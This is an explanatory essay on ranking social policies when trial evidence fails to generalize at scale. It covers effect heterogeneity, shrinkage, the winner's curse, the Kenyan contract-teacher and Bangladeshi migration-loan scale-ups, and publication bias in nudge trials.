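# Can AI systems reliably rank social policies when evidence fails to generalize?

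## What it takes to put policies in the right order

Policy evaluation studies what public programmes do for the people they serve, such as whether tutoring raises test scores or job training raises earnings. Much of its best evidence comes from randomized controlled trials (RCTs), which randomly assign people or places to a programme and compare them with those left out. Governments and charities that want to use this evidence usually have to rely on trials from another district or country, often run on a small scale. The effects found in those trials often shrink or vanish when a ministry runs the programme for everybody.

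To rank policies, someone has to estimate how well each programme would work at full scale in the place considering it, and then put the estimates in order. Experts have long done this, and researchers now also give the task to AI systems, chiefly large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce text. How well any forecaster can do, human or machine, depends partly on skill and partly on how much programme effects vary from place to place.

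A school district that wants higher mathematics scores and has money for one new programme might choose between individual tutoring during the school day and free breakfast for all pupils. Kraft (2020) uses these two programmes to show how hard it is to compare published results. One study found that tutoring raised mathematics achievement by 0.23 standard deviations, and another found that free breakfasts raised it by 0.09 standard deviations.

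These numbers are treatment effects, the average change in an outcome that a programme causes. In a trial, researchers subtract the comparison group's mean score from the treated group's. They then divide the result by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely pupils' scores vary, to put different tests on one scale. An effect of 0.23 SD would lift a pupil in the tutoring trial from the 50th percentile to the 59th. That is large for a school programme, since Kraft found a median effect of 0.10 SD across 747 education RCTs.

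The 0.23 figure for tutoring is the effect on pupils who actually received it. Many pupils who were offered a place never took it up, and the effect of the offer was 0.13 SD. A district can only make offers, so the relevant comparison is 0.13 against 0.09. This removes most of tutoring's lead, even if the trial's schools resemble the district's own.

That last question concerns external validity: how far a result found in one place, group or period holds in another. The term comes from the psychologist Donald Campbell, who, according to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), wanted researchers to judge a study first by its internal validity (whether its findings are credible for the people studied) and only second by its external validity. Random assignment secures the first. It gives no inherent advantage on the second. The next district may have different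 pupils, weaker tutors, another test, or a comparison group that already gets extra help. Differences of this kind produce heterogeneity, meaning real differences in a programme's effect between places, groups or implementers, apart from chance. (An implementer is the body that delivers the programme.)

### Size, sign and order

A forecaster can try to predict how large a policy's effect will be, whether it will be positive, or which of several policies will do best. A forecaster who does well at one of these tasks may do poorly at another.

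Suppose tutoring would raise scores in the district by 0.15 SD and breakfast by 0.10. One forecaster predicts 0.12 for tutoring and 0.13 for breakfast, and another predicts 0.30 and 0.20. The first forecaster's estimates are much closer, with a mean squared error (the average of the squared gaps between forecast and result) of 0.0009 against 0.016 for the second. But only the second forecaster ranks tutoring above breakfast, so the district would choose the wrong programme if it relied on the first.

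Predicting the sign of an effect is easier than it sounds, because most estimates are positive. About one in four of the effect sizes Kraft collected was zero or negative, so a forecaster who always answered "positive" would be right about three quarters of the time while knowing nothing about any programme. A positive effect can also be too small to be of much use. *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most*, a later article by Kraft, reports that 36% of effect sizes from such trials were below 0.05 SD, and a good many of those were positive.

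Exaggeration can change a ranking only if some effects are exaggerated more than others. If every published effect were twice the real one, as could happen if journals mostly print large results (publication bias), tutoring might appear to raise scores by 0.30 SD and breakfast by 0.20, when the true effects are 0.15 and 0.10. Tutoring would still rank first. But if it has to raise scores by 0.18 SD to be worth its price, a district that relies on the published effect will buy it at a loss. *MUSE* (2025), a paper on designing experiments with several treatments, gives this as a reason to care about bias, since an inflated estimate can lead to the adoption of something whose true benefit is below its cost.

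Uneven losses are worse because they can change the order. Tutoring, for example, may lose much of its effect when scaled up. *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?* (Kraft, Schueler and Falken, 2024) pooled 265 RCTs and found an average effect of 0.55 SD in programmes with fewer than 100 pupils and 0.14 SD in those with 1,000 or more. These are different programmes, so the gap may partly reflect differences other than size. But the paper also reports that larger programmes tend to have more pupils per tutor and provide less tutoring per pupil, and that the quality of delivery often declines.

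More recent evidence supports this. Researchers at the University of Chicago and the research organisation MDRC studied tutoring in eight large US districts in 2023–24 and found gains of 0.06 to 0.09 SD, no better than the published 0.09 for breakfast, according to THE Journal's *You've Paid for Tutoring. Here's How to Make Sure It Works* (2025). Kraft argues that a programme is harder to expand the more it requires staff to change what they do. Serving breakfast requires little of teachers, which is a reason to expect its effect to shrink less, though only measurement could confirm that. If breakfast did keep its 0.09, a district that had ranked the two programmes on the original trials would have chosen the worse one or gained nothing by its choice.

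### How local variation weakens a ranking

Statisticians who combine trials use a model with two levels, which Noma and Schwarzer (2026), in *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation*, set out in its standard form:

- estimate from a study = true effect in that place + sampling noise
- true effect in that place = overall mean + local departure

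The sampling noise comes from studying a limited number of people, and its typical size is the study's standard error. The standard deviation of the local departures is written τ (tau). Larger trials reduce the noise but not τ, because the local departures are real differences between places.

A district that has not yet run the programme is a fresh draw from the second level. If it uses the estimated mean as its forecast, it can go wrong because the mean is slightly off and because the district is not average. The two errors add up as variances:

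variance of the error in a new place = τ² + (standard error of the mean)²

Readers of research summaries often overlook the variation in effects. The confidence interval printed beside an average shows how precisely researchers know that average, but, as *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* stresses, it does not show how widely effects vary. A prediction interval accounts for both the uncertainty in the average and the variation in effects. For the 265 tutoring trials, the average was 0.42 SD and the prediction interval ran from −0.31 to 1.16.

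Suppose the district is choosing between policy A, tutoring, with an average effect of 0.15 SD across earlier studies, and policy B, breakfast, with an average of 0.10 SD, each with a standard error of 0.03. These are round figures, but close to the published ones for large tutoring programmes and for breakfast.

If there is no heterogeneity, τ is zero and every district gets the average effect. The estimated gap is 0.05, with a standard error of √(0.03² + 0.03²), or 0.042, so the gap is 1.18 standard errors. Under a normal distribution, the probability that A is better is about 0.88. Rücker and Schwarzer (2015), in *Ranking treatments in frequentist network meta-analysis works without resampling methods*, base their ranking of medical treatments on the same calculation.

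If τ is instead 0.10 for each policy and the local effects are independent, the error variance for each policy is 0.10² + 0.03² = 0.0109. The variance of the gap between them is twice that, 0.0218, so its standard deviation is 0.148. The gap of 0.05 is now only 0.34 standard deviations, and the probability that A is better in this district falls to about 0.63. Other values of τ give the following results.

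| Spread of local effects (τ) | A better than B | A above zero | B above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.69 |

At τ = 0.10, the district can be fairly sure that either programme would help, but it has little idea which would help more. Ranking a longer list is even harder. If a third policy is added with an average effect of 0.05 SD and the same standard error and spread, the chance that the predicted order is right for all three is about one in three.

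More trials of the usual kind would barely help, because even perfect knowledge of both averages would raise the probability of picking the better policy only from 0.63 to 0.64. Knowing in advance which districts suit which programme would help more. Under the same assumptions, a forecaster who could explain half the variance in local effects would pick the better policy about three times in four. A skilled expert or a good AI system could be useful for making such forecasts, but one that only recalls the averages from the literature cannot beat 0.64 here.

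Some of the calculation's assumptions are generous. It assumes that errors and local effects are normally distributed, and it starts with no prior preference for either policy. It also assumes that local effects are independent, which may be too pessimistic, since a well-run district might get more out of any programme. If the two local effects have a correlation of 0.5, the probability is 0.68.

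Ranking policies correctly also requires the new district to be the same sort of place as those already studied. *Understanding the Impact of Microcredit Expansions* (2015), an analysis of seven trials of small loans, explains that nobody should be able to predict how the sites' effects will rank before seeing the data, unless the model accounts for the information that makes the prediction possible. Results then carry over only to places that could plausibly have hosted such a trial. This excludes districts too disorganised to take part in research, which may well be the ones that need advice.

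The district also has to know τ, which it hardly can with only a handful of studies. In simulations, Noma and Schwarzer found that when studies were few, conventional 95% prediction intervals contained the new effect substantially less than 95% of the time, largely because the usual formulas use a rough estimate of τ as if it were exact. In practice, the district has to guess which row of the table applies, and the rows differ a good deal. Vivalt (2020), in *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, found a large amount of heterogeneity across evaluations.

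In a medical example, Rosenberger, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive P-score for treatment ranking in Bayesian network meta-analysis*, used 24 studies of ways to help people stop smoking to score four options from 0 to 1 by how certain it was that each was better than the others. Group counselling scored 0.88 and no contact 0.04. When the researchers rescored the options for a future study, allowing for heterogeneity between studies, these scores moved to 0.75 and 0.19. The order of the four options stayed the same, but was much less certain. As the heterogeneity (τ) grows, every score moves towards 0.5, the score an option would get if there were no evidence on whether it was better or worse than the others.

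### Shrinkage and the winner's curse

A district comparing trials will notice the largest estimates first, and these tend to be too large. The standard remedy is shrinkage, which pulls each estimate towards an average, more strongly the noisier it is. In the two-level model, an estimate keeps a share τ² / (τ² + standard error²) of its distance from the mean. *Shrinkage Estimators in Online Experiments* (2019) gives the intuition that one should shrink estimates heavily if noise explains most of the spread among them, and hardly at all if it explains little.

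Suppose school programmes average 0.10 SD with a τ of 0.10. A small tutoring pilot finds an effect of 0.30 with a standard error of 0.15, and a large breakfast study finds 0.20 with a standard error of 0.03. After shrinkage, the pilot keeps 31% of its distance from the mean and the large study keeps 92%, so tutoring falls to 0.16 and breakfast, at 0.19, now ranks first. If the standard errors had been equal, shrinkage would have moved both estimates toward the mean by the same proportion, and tutoring would still rank first.

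The usual form of shrinkage assumes that an estimate's precision is unrelated to the true effect. *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters* (2022) calls this assumption economically questionable and finds evidence against it in many contexts. Education seems to be one of them. In Kraft's collection, the median effect was 0.24 SD in studies of 100 pupils or fewer and 0.03 SD in studies of more than 2,000. Publication bias probably accounts for some of that difference. Even so, a district planning for thousands of pupils would do better to shrink a pilot's estimate towards the average for large programmes than towards the average for all programmes.

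The option with the highest estimate tends to disappoint because its estimate is, on average, too high. This is called the winner's curse. If ten programmes would each raise scores by exactly 0.10 SD, and each is tested in an unbiased trial with a standard error of 0.10, the highest of the ten estimates will average about 0.25 SD, two and a half times the true effect. Picking the highest estimate creates the bias because it favours trials that came out high by luck.

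Whether the overestimate matters depends on whether the task is to choose a policy or to estimate its effect. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) distinguish the overestimate of the chosen option from regret, the loss from not choosing the best one. In the example of ten identical programmes, the overestimate is 0.15 SD but the regret is zero, because all the programmes are equally good. In their simulations of experiments with two treatments, picking the treatment with the higher raw average limited regret best when one treatment really was better. For estimating the winner's value, they recommend corrections unless the treatments differ widely.

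Correcting for the winner's curse can change what a donor or official should conclude. *Inference on the Best Policies with Many Covariates* (2022) re-examined an experiment on charitable giving in which the second-best approach was to ask donors for 25% more than their highest past gift. After the correction, there was no longer enough evidence to call that approach effective.

Predictive models can have the same problem. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) shows that when the same data are used both to choose and to evaluate a policy, the search favours options that the model overestimates, even if its errors average zero. An official who has an AI system score two hundred programmes and takes the top five should expect some overestimation in those five scores.

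### Costs and values

A ranking of effects is still not a ranking of policies, because programmes differ in price. Kraft counts less than $500 per pupil as low cost and $4,000 or more as high, and a small effect at the low end can be the better buy. Costs also undo some of the comfort in even exaggeration. Say that tutoring must raise scores by 0.18 SD to repay its cost, and breakfast by 0.09. On published effects of 0.30 and 0.20, tutoring has the larger surplus, 0.12 against 0.11. Halve both effects and tutoring falls short by 0.03 while breakfast still comes out 0.01 ahead. (A district that ranks by effect per dollar escapes this, since halving every effect leaves those ratios in the same order.)

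The right order also depends on what the district wants. Breakfast feeds children who arrive hungry, a benefit that a mathematics test does not measure. From an accurate forecast, the district could learn how much each programme would raise scores and how many more children would eat in the morning, but it would still have to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

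## Contract teachers in Kenya and migration loans in Bangladesh

Two programmes, one in Kenya and one in Bangladesh, succeeded in early trials and were then greatly expanded. Kenya's government hired extra schoolteachers on short contracts, and a charity in Bangladesh offered poor households small loans to go and look for seasonal work. When researchers measured the effects again at the larger scale, most of each effect had disappeared, although the contract and the loan had hardly changed. The researchers also collected enough information about delivery to suggest why, so it is possible to ask whether anyone could have predicted the loss.

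### Kenya: the same contract from two employers

A contract teacher works for a fixed term, with lower pay and less job security than a civil-service teacher. Schools can afford an extra teacher on these terms, and the teacher has a reason to work hard because the school can choose not to renew the contract. Early trials were encouraging. Duflo, Dupas and Kremer, in *School Governance, Teacher Incentives, and Pupil-Teacher Ratios*, studied a charity's programme in western Kenya that let parent-teacher associations hire novice teachers. First-grade classes shrank from 82 pupils to 44 on average. The new teachers earned about a quarter of civil-service pay and missed one fewer day a week than civil-service teachers, and their pupils learned more. Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2013), in *Scaling Up What Works*, put that gain at 0.21 SD. They also list gains of 0.28 SD from a charity's tutors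 in urban India and about 0.15 SD from contract teachers in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh.

In 2009 the Kenyan government announced that it would fund contract teachers across the country. The economists Tessa Bold, Mwangi Kimenyi, Germano Mwabu, Alice Ng'ang'a and Justin Sandefur ran a trial as part of the reform, using 192 crowded government primary schools from all eight provinces. They randomly assigned 64 schools to receive a contract teacher under the Ministry of Education, 64 to receive one under World Vision Kenya, the local affiliate of an international charity, and 64 to receive none. The teachers' contracts were identical, and one team tested all the pupils.

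Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, found that scores in English and mathematics rose by 0.18 SD where the charity ran the programme, but by only 0.02 SD, which is indistinguishable from zero, where the ministry ran it. On these estimates, a ministry that relied on the charity's result would have wrongly ranked contract teachers above an alternative that reliably raised scores by 0.10 SD.

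The zero estimate for the ministry is uncertain. Before the trial, pupils in the ministry's schools scored higher than pupils in the charity's, and the figures above adjust for that difference. Without the adjustment, the gains are 0.15 SD under the charity and 0.12 under the ministry. Bold and colleagues reasonably defend the adjustment, arguing that the initial difference was probably luck because they drew the lots properly and found no worrying flaw in the tests. But even the adjusted estimate for the ministry has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.16 to 0.20, which includes the charity's 0.18.

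*The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning*, a summary of the trial by the research network J-PAL, reports the government result as no impact, without qualification. A person or an AI system that learned of the trial from this summary would think the failure was more clear-cut than the data show.

Of the ministry's recruits, 20% had post-secondary education, against 2% of the charity's. Two thirds were friends or relatives of existing teachers or school committee members, against 37% of the charity's, which looks like favouritism. But neither education nor connections was significantly related to how much pupils' scores improved, so these differences don't show that the ministry hired worse teachers. The charity may still have attracted more motivated people, which a survey of qualifications would not detect. Bold and colleagues think this unlikely, because the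 charity had no history of employing teachers and each teacher's contract was with the school.

Administration differed more. The ministry's teachers waited about three months for their pay on average, compared with about two for the charity's. Each extra month of delay was associated with a loss of 0.06 SD, about a third of the gap between the two employers. Fewer of the ministry's schools had a monitoring visit (85% against 96%). Researchers also found fewer of the ministry's teachers at school (63% against 73%), though that difference could be due to chance.

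In October 2010, four months into the trial and without waiting for its results, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers nationwide. The teachers' union demanded permanent posts and union wages for them, sued, and eventually held a national strike. In September 2011 the government gave in and gave all 18,000 teachers permanent civil service jobs.

None of this formally covered the teachers in the trial. But a short contract motivates a teacher only if she believes keeping the job depends on her work. A teacher hired by the government had some reason to expect the union to win her a permanent post however she performed. About 38% of the ministry's teachers said the union had represented their interests, compared with 15% of the charity's. In the ministry's schools, gains were about 0.3 SD lower where the teacher had been in contact with the union, and about 0.25 SD lower where one of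 the 18,000 worked in the same school. Neither made any difference in the charity's schools.

Bold and colleagues attribute roughly half of the gap to this backlash. That share is tentative because both estimates are only weakly significant and union contact was not random. The schools that union officials chose to visit may have had other problems.

The trial also varied teachers' pay, who hired them, and whether the school's management committee, which includes parents, was trained to oversee the teacher. With high pay and a trained committee, the charity's schools gained 0.81 SD when they did their own hiring and 0.16 SD when the charity's staff did it. Under the ministry the order reversed, with gains of 0.11 SD for local hiring and 0.53 SD for central hiring. Only four schools tried each of these combinations, so the estimates are very rough, but they raise the possibility that the best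 design for a charity is the wrong one for a ministry. The government left out the committee training in its national programme. The closest match in the trial, with high pay, central hiring and no training, had the worst estimate of any ministry version, at −0.25 SD.

Geographic differences, the usual worry about external validity, would not have helped a forecaster predict this result from the earlier trials. In their 2013 version, Bold and colleagues compared effects across localities and found no geographic reason to doubt the earlier studies. The one useful hint was that existing staff were already using the programme to their own advantage. Duflo and colleagues reported that about a third of the contract posts went to relatives of existing teachers, and that civil-service teachers put in less effort once the programme began.

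However, a small trial gives a national union little reason to object, so the trial could not show how the union would respond to 18,000 hires. To predict that, a forecaster needed to know how teachers' unions had responded elsewhere. They had opposed comparable reforms in India, Latin America and the United States, though Chile's had cooperated with one. It was also public knowledge that the ministry was poorly administered. Kenya's anti-corruption commission had estimated that 14% of the teachers on the government payroll did not exist.

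Government programmes have smaller effects on average in Vivalt's collection of evaluations, but it would not have been safe to assume that every programme fails once the government takes it over. Bold and colleagues point to Kenya's national deworming campaign, which also grew out of a trial, as a success.

### Bangladesh: a forecast and its result

In the Rangpur region of northern Bangladesh, farm work is scarce between planting and harvest, just as food prices rise. Many landless households send someone to work elsewhere for two or three months, but others cannot raise the bus fare. *Underinvestment in a Profitable Technology* (Bryan, Chowdhury and Mobarak, 2014) reports an experiment that offered randomly chosen households $8.50 if they sent a migrant. The offer led 22% of them to send one, and consumption at home rose significantly. One and three years later, with no further payment,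 these households were still 8 to 10 percentage points more likely to send a migrant than the comparison group.

The charity Evidence Action developed the idea into No Lean Season, a programme of small interest-free loans, and researchers kept testing it as it grew. *Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale* (Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues, 2023), a draft marked preliminary, compares the rounds of testing. The early trials took place in two districts, and the programme later spread to the region's six other districts.

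| Round | Households offered money | Who made the offers | Rise in migration (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 1,292 | Research team | 22 |
| 2014 | 5,764 | Local lender under close supervision | 25 where few in a village got offers, 40 where most did |
| 2017 | 158,014 in all districts | Local lender by itself | 4 in the original districts, indistinguishable from zero |
| 2018 | 143,721 in all districts | Local lender by itself | 12 in the original districts, about zero in the new ones |

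GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities to donors, named No Lean Season one of its nine top charities in late 2017, based partly on a written forecast of the programme's effect. GiveWell's *Update on No Lean Season's top charity status* explains the forecast. Staff reasoned that the 2014 villages where most eligible households got offers were the closest match to the programme at scale. They took 80% of the effect found there because other trials had gone less well. One of these, an unpublished trial in 2013, had failed to raise migration at all, possibly because of political violence that year. The 80% figure was an educated guess, not a formal calculation.

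Applied to the 40 points in the table, the guess comes to 32 points, but the result in the 2017 round was 4. A plain average of the three trials, counting the failed one as zero, would have given about 21, which is closer but still far too high. GiveWell had a sensible reason for choosing the 2014 villages as the nearest match, since they resembled the full programme in how many households got offers. But they differed from it in how closely the people making the offers were supervised.

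After the 2017 result, GiveWell cut the 80% to 40%, or about 16 points. This was close to the 12 points researchers later measured in the original districts, but much too high for the new districts.

The error was large enough to change a ranking. GiveWell had rated the programme about five times as cost-effective as giving cash. If that ratio changes in proportion to the number of extra migrants, as it did in GiveWell's revision, an effect of 4 points lowers it to about 0.6, which ranks the loans below cash. An effect of 12 points gives about 1.9, which keeps them above it. The two at-scale rounds therefore give different rankings, but the estimates are too noisy to show that the programme did better in the second.

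Evidence Action stopped raising money for No Lean Season in November 2018 and closed it in mid-2019. The disappointing trial was only part of the reason. In *We’re Shutting Down No Lean Season, Our Seasonal Migration Program*, the charity explains that it had also broken with its local partner over allegations of attempted bribery, which an independent investigation could not corroborate. Finding a new partner and rebuilding might have taken one to two years. Evidence Action made the decision before it had the 2018 results, and it said it was not calling migration subsidies ineffective.

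### How the loans missed their targets

Mitchell and colleagues attribute the lost effect to what they call delegation risk. They sort poor households by how a loan would affect them. Regular migrants would send someone to the city with or without the loan, never-migrants would stay home either way, and induced migrants would go only if they got the loan. Nearly all the programme's benefit comes from the induced migrants.

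Nobody can tell by looking whether a household belongs to this last group. Researchers can estimate the number of induced migrants by comparing migration in villages with and without loans, but a manager cannot pay a loan officer for finding them. The manager can count loans, and in 2017, 85% of the officers had an explicit target for how many to make. An officer with a target and little time does best to start with households that migrate every year, since they are easy to identify and likely to accept. They also tend to come forward first, because they have already made their plans. Most officers hit their target almost exactly, and lending nearly stopped once it reached the planned total of 40,000. More than a third of the households that accepted an offer never received the money.

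In 2018 the lender dropped the targets and told officers to look for people who needed a loan to migrate. The number of loans rose to nearly 90,000. Officers were still short of time, and those who made too few loans were unlikely to keep their jobs. Only about half of the households that should have received a loan offer remembered getting one. Households with a history of migration and more adult men were the most likely to remember an offer, and they are also the most likely to migrate without help.

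This fits the theory, but memory is an imperfect measure of what officers did. A family already planning a trip may pay more attention to an offer of money for it, and the researchers could not match their survey to the lender's records to check. They also calculated that officers put nearly twice as much effort into regular migrants who would take a loan as into induced migrants. They assumed that the mix of households had not changed since the early trials, then solved for the effort that would produce the 2018 results. The calculation therefore shows only that poor targeting could account for the missing effect.

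The rival explanations did worse when the researchers tested them. Above-average rainfall lowered the effect by only about 3 points, an estimate that could be due to chance. Households had also become better off since 2008. To test whether this explained the smaller effect, the researchers trained a machine-learning model on the 2008 trial to estimate how the effect varied with calories, schooling, land and family size, then applied it to the 2018 population. The model, which had detailed data on the families but none on the loan officers, predicted an effect of 21.9 points, almost the same as in 2008. The measured effect was 12 points.

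The lender's own records did not reveal the problem either. In 2018, 41% of eligible households took a loan and migrated, against 42% in 2008, so by this measure the programme was working about as well as before. Monitoring only loans and journeys would have missed the problem, because without a comparison group it could not show who would have migrated anyway. Before the 2017 results, GiveWell had questioned whether Evidence Action's monitoring would detect differences from the way the trials had worked.

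Bryan, Mobarak and colleagues (2019), in *Lessons learned from a scaleup of a seasonal migration RCT in Bangladesh*, had already concluded that administration can limit a programme at scale even when delivery changes little. Some of the risk was visible in 2008, when 36% of households in the comparison group sent a migrant without any incentive, so there were many regular migrants who could take the loans. But the research team made the offers in that trial, so it could not show how loan officers with targets would behave. A forecaster would have needed the lender's staffing plan and pay rules to predict that, and these did not exist until years later.

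### Wages, staff and first sites

A programme can also change the market around it as it grows. If thousands of extra migrants arrive in a city at once, they may push down wages there or take jobs from people who would have come anyway. Mitchell and colleagues tested for this by leaving one village without loans in the middle of each group of villages that had them. Migration from the villages without loans did not fall and may have risen slightly. Innovations for Poverty Action's *No Lean Season* (2016) reports that larger-scale emigration raised both wages and working hours for those who stayed behind. The first trial could not have measured the effects on other migrants or on village wages well, because it made offers to only about 14% of eligible households in each village. To measure them, researchers had to run the 2014 round, which made offers to as many as 70%.

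Skilled staff may be harder to find for a large programme than for a small one. In the Kenyan trial, the contract posts stood empty about 30% of the time, even though a hiring freeze had left many qualified graduates waiting for teaching jobs. Roughly one school in eight never hired anyone, mostly in remote parts of Eastern province. Offering $121 a month instead of $67 raised the share of months with a teacher in post by about 12 percentage points. Bold and colleagues conclude that a shortage of willing teachers could hold back a low-cost national programme in some areas. An earlier trial took place only in western Kenya, so it could not have measured how hard it would be to staff schools in the remote east. Bold and colleagues' trial measured this and estimated the effect of better pay, but the government went ahead with national hiring before the results were available.

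The places that host a programme first may also suit it unusually well. In the same year that the Bangladeshi loans raised migration by 12 percentage points in the original two districts, they had no measurable effect in the six new ones. The new districts were nearby, and their eligible households were similar in income, education, family size and past migration. When all eight districts are pooled, the effect is indistinguishable from zero in both years. A forecaster could not have found this difference in the 2008 report, or even in the surveys taken in the new districts before the loans went out.

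It is easier to find out how researchers chose their sites than how much the choice affected their results. In Kenya, the ministry and the charity World Vision chose the trial's districts partly by where World Vision had offices, and it works in only a small fraction of the country. The gain of 0.18 SD therefore comes from places where the charity already had staff, and the trial gives no estimate of the gain it could achieve elsewhere.

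## Nudges in journals and nudges in government

The contract teachers and the migration loans worked in early trials but had much smaller effects when somebody else ran them. An effect can also appear to shrink at scale because the early estimates were too high. The clearest evidence of this comes from nudges, because two teams working with US governments kept a record of every trial they ran, whatever the result.

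A nudge changes how a choice is presented to influence what people do, without forbidding any option or significantly changing the costs. Typical nudges are reminders, shorter forms, and notices telling drivers that most people pay their parking fines on time. The two US teams, often called nudge units, began work in 2015. The Office of Evaluation Sciences serves federal agencies, and the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation, has worked with more than 50 cities. In one federal trial, staff rewrote the standard email asking military personnel to re-enrol in a savings plan. The new version was simpler and more personal, set out clear steps, and stressed what the reader stood to lose. The staff then compared re-enrolment between people who got the old email and those who got the new one.

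DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, obtained the results of all the trials the two units had run up to July 2019. They kept 126 RCTs, which tested 241 nudges on more than 23 million people. For comparison, they used 26 RCTs from academic journals, which tested 74 nudges on about 505,000 people. Every trial measured whether people took a particular action, such as paying a bill or getting a vaccine. DellaVigna and Linos left out cash incentives and changes to the default (what happens if a person does nothing).

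The journal nudges raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points on average, a 33.4% increase over the control group. The units' nudges raised it by 1.4 points, an increase of 8.0%. A few very large effects pull up both averages, so the medians are lower, at 4.1 and 0.5 points.

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2022) objected in *Meaningless Means #2*, on the blog Data Colada, that the 8.7 average includes invalid tests and mixes results that nobody can sensibly average. In their published response, DellaVigna and Linos called the criticisms "largely fair" and admitted some errors in their data. In *Scaling Nudges*, Saccardo, Dai and colleagues (2025) corrected the problems they found and added more journal trials, but academics' nudges still had effects 5.7 points larger than the government's.

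### How publication inflates an average

Suppose a nudge raises take-up from 20% to 22%, a true effect of 2 points. Each of 1,000 research teams tests it on 500 people, with a control group of another 500. The standard error of each estimate is about 2.5 points. By the usual convention, a result is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which is 4.9 points here. Only teams that overestimate the effect by luck can reach that threshold. About 123 of the 1,000 do, and their estimates average 6.1 points, compared with 1.4 for the other 877.

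If journals printed all 1,000 results, the errors would cancel and the average would be 2. If instead all 123 significant results were published but only one in ten of the others was, because journals rejected the rest or the teams never wrote them up, the literature would contain 123 results averaging 6.1 and about 88 averaging 1.4. The published average would be 4.2 points, about twice the true effect, even though every team ran an honest trial.

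Larger trials mostly prevent this. With 10,000 people in each group, the standard error falls to about 0.57 points, and an effect of only 1.1 points is significant. About 94% of the teams reach that threshold, and the average published effect under the same selection is 2.1 points.

The journal trials were much smaller than the units' trials. The median journal nudge went to 484 people, enough to reliably detect only effects of 6.3 points or more, while the median unit nudge went to 10,006, enough to detect effects of 0.8 points. The journal trials also show signs of selection. DellaVigna and Linos counted nine papers whose strongest result was within one standard error above the significance threshold, and only two where it was within one standard error below. The units' trials showed no such jump at the threshold. Only three of the 26 journal papers had no significant nudge, and two of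 those emphasized a significant result for a subgroup or another outcome.

DellaVigna and Linos estimated from this pattern that a trial with no significant result had about a tenth of the usual chance of publication. Without that selection, the journal average would be 3.9 points instead of 8.7. They conclude that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70% of the gap between journals and units. That share is uncertain because the 3.9 estimate has a standard error of 1.9. Other versions of the model in the article's supplement put the corrected average between 2.8 and 5.2, although the version that gives 5.2 fits the data poorly.

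Selective publication favors nudges that work better than average as well as trials with lucky results. In simulations based on the model, the journal nudges average 7.3 points with selective publication and 3.8 without it. If the same trials had the units' large samples but still went through the selection, the average would fall only to 6.3. Samples of that size leave little room for luck, so most of the remaining excess must come from nudges that work better than average. Some of a particular published nudge's apparent advantage may therefore be real, but the published average is a poor guide to how well an untried nudge would work. DellaVigna and Linos could not measure the two influences directly because the units' trials did not repeat the published ones.

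Most of the rest of the gap comes from the kinds of nudges each group used. Researchers delivered 28% of the journal nudges in person, while the units delivered fewer than 1% in person and relied mainly on emails, letters and postcards. More of the journal trials also involved redesigning the choice itself (20% against 6%) or concerned the environment (14% against 1%). All of these features are associated with larger effects. Some of this difference is a real consequence of scale, since an agency that has to reach a million people will probably write to them instead of visiting.

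DellaVigna and Linos think 1.4 points is probably a lower bound on what nudges can achieve for a government, partly because an agency can adopt the best version from each trial. But DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2022) found in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* that city departments kept using the tested nudge after only 27% of 73 trials.

### What happens to the order

The averages that DellaVigna and Linos report for six broad types of nudge suggest that publication inflates the apparent effects of some types more than others, which would make journals an unreliable guide for an official choosing between them.

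| Type of nudge | Average effect in journals (points) | Average effect in units (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Simplification and information | 16.3 | 1.2 |
| Social cues | 13.8 | 0.9 |
| Framing and formatting | 13.5 | 1.4 |
| Personal motivation | 9.6 | 1.8 |
| Choice design | 8.9 | 7.0 |
| Reminders and planning prompts | 5.0 | 2.5 |

The two rankings are almost the reverse of each other. An official who relied on the journals would have ranked simplification and social cues highest, but these did worst in the units' trials. The comparison is rough because the journal figure for simplification comes from only four nudges in two papers, many nudges combine several types, and the trials dealt with different behaviours. The two sources agree better when the same nudges are grouped by policy area, with the environment first and work and education last in both.

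Selective publication can change a ranking by itself, because it inflates the published effects of small trials more than those of large ones. In the example above, a nudge with a true effect of 2 points has a published average of 4.2 when researchers test it only in small trials. A better nudge, with a true effect of 3 points, would rank second if they tested it only in large trials, because its published average would be about 3.0.

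Interventions can also keep the same ranking when their effects shrink greatly. *How Well Do Nudges Work?* describes a ten-week trial of four simplified nutrition labels in 60 supermarkets. The effects were on average 17 times smaller than in the published literature, but the four labels ranked in the same order as in laboratory studies. Both rankings compared the same labels, designed for the same purpose, whereas the table compares averages over very different trials. This suggests that published evidence is safer for choosing between close alternatives tested side by side than for choosing between whole categories.

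### What the practitioners expected

DellaVigna and Linos also asked 237 people, recruited through email lists and Twitter, to predict the two averages. The survey explained where the trials came from and gave the units' average control-group take-up. The median prediction was 6 points for the journals, somewhat below the actual 8.7, and 4 points for the units, nearly three times the actual 1.4.

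Forecasters with more experience made more accurate predictions. The median prediction for the units was 5 points among researchers who had never run a field experiment, 3.5 among those who had run at least five, and 1.95 among the 28 respondents who worked in nudge units. In a 2020 version of the article, DellaVigna and Linos describe these practitioners as "almost perfectly calibrated". That is a little generous, since 1.95 is about 40% too high, but the other groups were much further off.

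As far as DellaVigna and Linos know, the practitioners had no in-house average to consult. They did have experience of trials that never became papers, as most of the units' trials had not (only 16 of 126 had). About half of the units' nudges had no significant positive effect, and 5% had a significant effect in the wrong direction, compared with none of the 74 journal nudges. Practitioners also knew how much an agency's rules can change a trial's design. Unit staff typically rated their trials 3 on a scale of 1 to 5 for how close they came to the ones they had wanted to run, while most journal authors answered 4 or 5.

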